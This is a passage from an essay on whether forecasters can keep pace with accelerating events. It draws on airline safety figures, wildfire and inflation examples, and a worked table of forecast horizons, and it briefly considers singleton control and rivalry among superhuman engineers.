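Intelligence can also prevent accidents. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated that one airline passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Aircraft, routes and airlines changed greatly over those 50 years, but predictions that a given passenger would arrive safely became more reliable. Flying became safer largely because people investigated each crash and corrected its causes, a method that is harder to use when the first accident is a catastrophe.

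Control can also lead to larger disruptions later. For much of the twentieth century, American foresters put out small fires as fast as they could, and the dead wood that built up fed larger ones. Central banks in the euro area kept inflation near 2% for most of two decades, until it reached 10.6% in October 2022. A forecaster who has seen only the quiet years will underestimate the probability of such events. A controlled world is also predictable only to someone who knows what the controller wants. A singleton with locked-in values would be the extreme case of control, while rival controllers with opposite plans would bring back the problems of mutual prediction.

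### When each side wins

For a forecaster who only watches, the result depends on how long the acceleration lasts. Suppose that every five years the speed of events doubles and forecasters become ten times more precise. The other numbers start as in the first example.

| Years from the start | Speed of events | Tolerable ÷ initial error | Horizon in calendar years | Horizon in events (years at the original pace) |
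| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 10,000 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| 15 | 8 | 100,000 | 2.1 | 16.6 |
| 25 | 32 | 10 million | 0.7 | 23.3 |

The calendar horizon shrinks here even though precision grows much faster than speed, because the horizon grows only with the logarithm of precision. If the acceleration stopped after 15 years and forecasters kept improving at the same rate, the horizon would lengthen again by about five months every five years. It would take another 55 years to return to 6.6 years. If small errors double faster than large ones, the horizon might never return to that length.

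Better forecasters gain on a changing world more easily when the details of a question cancel out, as they do in the price of solar panels. They also gain when someone with known aims can correct deviations before they grow too large, and when most of the agents involved want others to predict them. They fall behind when events depend on the content of a single discovery, when equally matched rivals benefit from surprising each other, or when a process moves too fast for anyone to correct it.

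One society could easily contain both kinds of question. Superhuman engineers might keep the electricity supply so steady that an unaugmented person could count on it for decades. But if the companies that employ them were equally matched rivals, that person, and perhaps the engineers too, might be unable to predict which company would be ahead by the end of the month.
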